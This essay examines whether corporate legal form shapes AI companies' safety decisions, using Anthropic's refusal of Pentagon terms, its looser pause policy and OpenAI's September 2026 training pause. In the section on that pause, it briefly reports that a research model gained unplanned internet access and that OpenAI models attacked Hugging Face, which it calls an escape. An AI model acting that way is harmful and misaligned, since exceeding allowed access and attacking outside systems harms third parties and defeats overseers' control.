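By early 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

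The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

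On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

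The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because it also covered contractors that build Claude into the department's systems. Anthropic's revenue kept growing anyway and its listing broke records, so the company could afford the refusal, though Amodei could not have known that in February.

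Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim that financial interest always wins. It may have been partly good marketing, since it advertised the company's caution to customers and researchers, but a skeptic could use that argument to dismiss any sacrifice that a company survives.

The legal form had little visible effect on the decision. Amodei himself met Hegseth, and there is no public evidence that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust made it. According to the blog post *the trust*, directors chosen by the trust became a majority only on April 14, seven weeks later. An ordinary company could also have refused, since the business judgment rule generally protects decisions about which contracts to sign. PBC status would have given the directors an extra defense against an angry investor, but none against the government, which was the source of the pressure.

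### Promises to stop

On the day of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was relaxing its main safety policy. The company had previously paused development of a model if it could be classified as dangerous, but would now stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) attributes the change to competition.

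Keeping the old promise could have cost the company far more than the Pentagon contract. A developer that pauses development can keep selling its existing products, but it may lose many of its customers if it falls six months behind. The earlier policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust, but the promise was still dropped.

Anthropic can defend the change as faithful to its mission. Mowshowitz takes its stock-market filing to mean that the company won't slow frontier development by itself, and he thinks the whole industry would have to act. Fried and Reiter argue that competitors without a similar mission will rush to take up whatever a cautious company gives up. If so, a company that pauses alone loses a great deal and protects almost nobody. But this defense would justify nearly any retreat as long as a less careful rival exists.

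In the same week, Anthropic kept its limits on military use and loosened its promise to pause. Its founders, directors and legal form were the same for both decisions, so the legal form can't explain the difference. A better explanation is what the company was likely to lose by keeping each commitment, and what it thought keeping it would achieve.

OpenAI had already made a similar exception in April 2025, when its Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI was then still a capped-profit company under a nonprofit's full control, so its conversion to a PBC six months later cannot have caused the change.

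Companies with different legal forms have also changed their policies on military work in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Its president, Max Tegmark, said of the old bans, "Boy oh boy has that changed," in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is probably the best evidence for Lévesque's conclusion, although Anthropic did not fully reverse course and faced consequences for that.

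Companies' safety grades don't follow legal form closely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though neither is a benefit corporation.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

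The direct cost of the pause was probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars at most. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, stopping all of it for 11 days would have wasted about $580 million. The pause covered only part of the work, though the 2026 budget is probably larger. Losing 11 days to competitors may have mattered more than the money.

It is unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee or OpenAI's managers ordered the pause. The restructuring agreements made the pause easy to defend, because they bar directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But an ordinary company in the same position might well have paused too. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and a second escape could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws.

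### Other explanations

At least five other things could account for these decisions. The table shows how well each fits.

| Explanation | Refusing the Pentagon | Loosening the promise to pause | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' convictions | Fits | Fits if they thought a lone pause was useless | Possible |
| Competition | Points the other way | Fits well | Points the other way |
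| Reputation | Fits, if customers value caution | Points the other way | Fits, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Recruitment | Fits, if staff care about the limits | Could point either way | Possible |
| Regulation | Points the other way, since the government wanted fewer limits | Little bearing | Fits |
| Legal form | Allowed it | Allowed it | Allowed it, and barred one objection |

The effect of legal form is hardest to separate from the effect of the founders' convictions. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). People with that obsession are more likely both to set up a trust and to refuse a defense secretary. So Anthropic could behave differently from its competitors even if the trust had no effect.

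Competition may come to influence AI companies more than it did in 2026. Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models much more careful about dangerous questions, but that they might reconsider as they lose business to open Chinese models that will answer almost anything.

Recruitment could push a company toward its mission or toward profit. Researchers who joined because they worry about AI may leave if the company drops a limit they care about. But they are also paid in shares, and Fried and Reiter cite an argument that employees paid this way care more about profit than about the social mission. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave.

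### What three companies can show

Lévesque compares companies with three different structures. If they all give way under the same pressure, none of those structures can reliably withstand it. But her study cannot easily show that the structures have no effect, because each company might have given way sooner or further without its structure.

Comparing a company's conduct before and after a change in its legal form doesn't isolate the effect of the form. OpenAI's form changed in October 2025, but its competitors improved, its costs rose and the government's demands changed at about the same time. If its conduct is different in 2027, any of these changes could explain the difference. Anthropic's trust gained its powers in stages while the company grew much larger, so comparing the company's early and later years has the same problem.

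Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had requested two delays became public only because Elon Musk sued. If such structures work mostly by stopping bad ideas early, their successes will be much less visible to the public than their failures. On the other hand, a company has good reason to publicize its sacrifices and keep quiet about its compromises.

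Researchers who study ordinary benefit corporations and foundation-owned companies also struggle to separate the effects of a legal form from the effects of the kind of people who choose it, even with hundreds or thousands of companies to compare. With only three companies, the best evidence would be minutes or testimony showing that a duty or protection created by the form led directors to make a decision they would otherwise have avoided. No such record is public for any of the decisions above.

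### The case that form matters

A mission-driven form allows directors to make a costly choice and makes it harder to punish them for it. Directors of a public benefit corporation who turned down the Pentagon could openly cite the mission as their reason. Shareholders who object can't replace the directors whom the trust selects. An executive who knows this may take a harder line in negotiations, even if the trustees say nothing.

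In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), corporate governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that the purpose of the controlling body affects how a company sees a contract. They describe Anthropic as a "socially oriented" business because its trust takes no profit and exists to oversee how the company develops AI. OpenAI used to be one too, but they think it now works mainly as an "income-generating" business that earns money for a charitable parent. Its directors can therefore present a Pentagon contract as a way to pay for medical research. Anthropic's directors could not make that argument, so the conflict with its mission was harder to avoid.

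The theory fits the Pentagon dispute, but one dispute is weak evidence, and the theory doesn't explain why Anthropic loosened its safety policy in the same week. The contrast has also weakened since the paper was written in April. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October, so its directors can now say that a profitable contract raises the value of shares promised to the public.

Eldar and Ørberg compare the OpenAI Foundation to the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter reply that the Danish foundation's interests largely match those of investors, because it needs dividends to pay for most of its aims. The OpenAI Foundation's only goal, they argue, is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, which could require it to stop a very profitable project. They accept, though, that directors who also sit on the Foundation's board will enjoy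 having more money to give away, and they doubt that the current directors will harm investors soon. Both pairs expect OpenAI to behave commercially for now and disagree mainly about whether that will last.

### The case that it does not

The legal permission that protects a costly choice also protects the opposite one. If Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms, its directors could have said that supporting a democratic government served humanity, or that working with the Pentagon would let them encourage caution. A court would almost certainly not have overturned that decision. The law would not have required the trust to object either, and the trustees could have concluded in good faith that Amodei was right to accept.

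The trust is also a weak check on individual decisions, because the trustees act mainly by choosing directors. Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that dismissing directors takes effort and that the trustees might be unable to replace most of the board. The trust needs a board committee's consent for one of its four seats, and the founders are expected to control that committee.

Soon after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that AI companies need so much cash that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". A chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* takes a similar view, drawing on "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and lax law. The chapter raises the possibility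 that AI companies chose the wrong target when they reduced their shareholders' power.

In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, published by Basis Point Insight, the management scholar Christopher Marquis calls AI companies' use of PBC status a successful form of "ethics-washing". He still wants governments and investors to pay more attention to corporate governance. He objects that the present legal forms demand too little, which doesn't rule out that a stricter one would work.

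These arguments show persuasively that legal form does not determine what a company does, but they are weaker evidence that it makes no difference. The forms that AI companies have chosen seem to have a limited effect by making a sacrifice safer for leaders who already want to make it, which can affect how much they are willing to give up.

### Guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that trustees and nonprofit directors will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think these overseers may also do too much, and cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about 20 years, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private.

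In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Boycotts of Unilever, divestment by several American states and a series of lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had therefore hurt Unilever's investors and led Unilever to make permanent arrangements for the sales they wanted to end. Fried and Reiter say OpenAI's directors also hurt investors and their own cause in 2023, because the crisis put investors at risk, and safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

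Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such arrangements fail, but they show that legal form can change what a company does. Without their special powers, the directors of Ben & Jerry's could not have announced the boycott, and OpenAI's could not have dismissed Altman against investors' wishes. Neither board could control what happened next, because other people owned Ben & Jerry's parent company and OpenAI's employees could quit.

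Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should be wary of such guardians unless a large majority of investors can remove them, as under Anthropic's 2023 failsafe. This removal power would protect investors' money but would also make it riskier for a guardian to order an expensive delay.

### Pressure from outside

Lévesque doubts that structure is enough, so she looks for remedies outside the company. She expects going public to make the mission harder to keep, but also to make shareholder activism possible and bring the stricter disclosure duties of securities law. Gadinis also expects companies to answer more questions once they are public, partly because the law requires it and partly because they want investors to trust them.

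On a podcast about Anthropic's filing, Frazier's *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Tallarita also discussed what might make safety commitments last. The podcast considered commitments in "stark tension with profit".

Disclosure could supply some of the missing evidence. A shareholder could propose that Anthropic report whether its directors voted on the February change to the safety policy and what advice the trust gave. The founders have enough votes to defeat the proposal, but they might find it awkward to explain why they opposed it.
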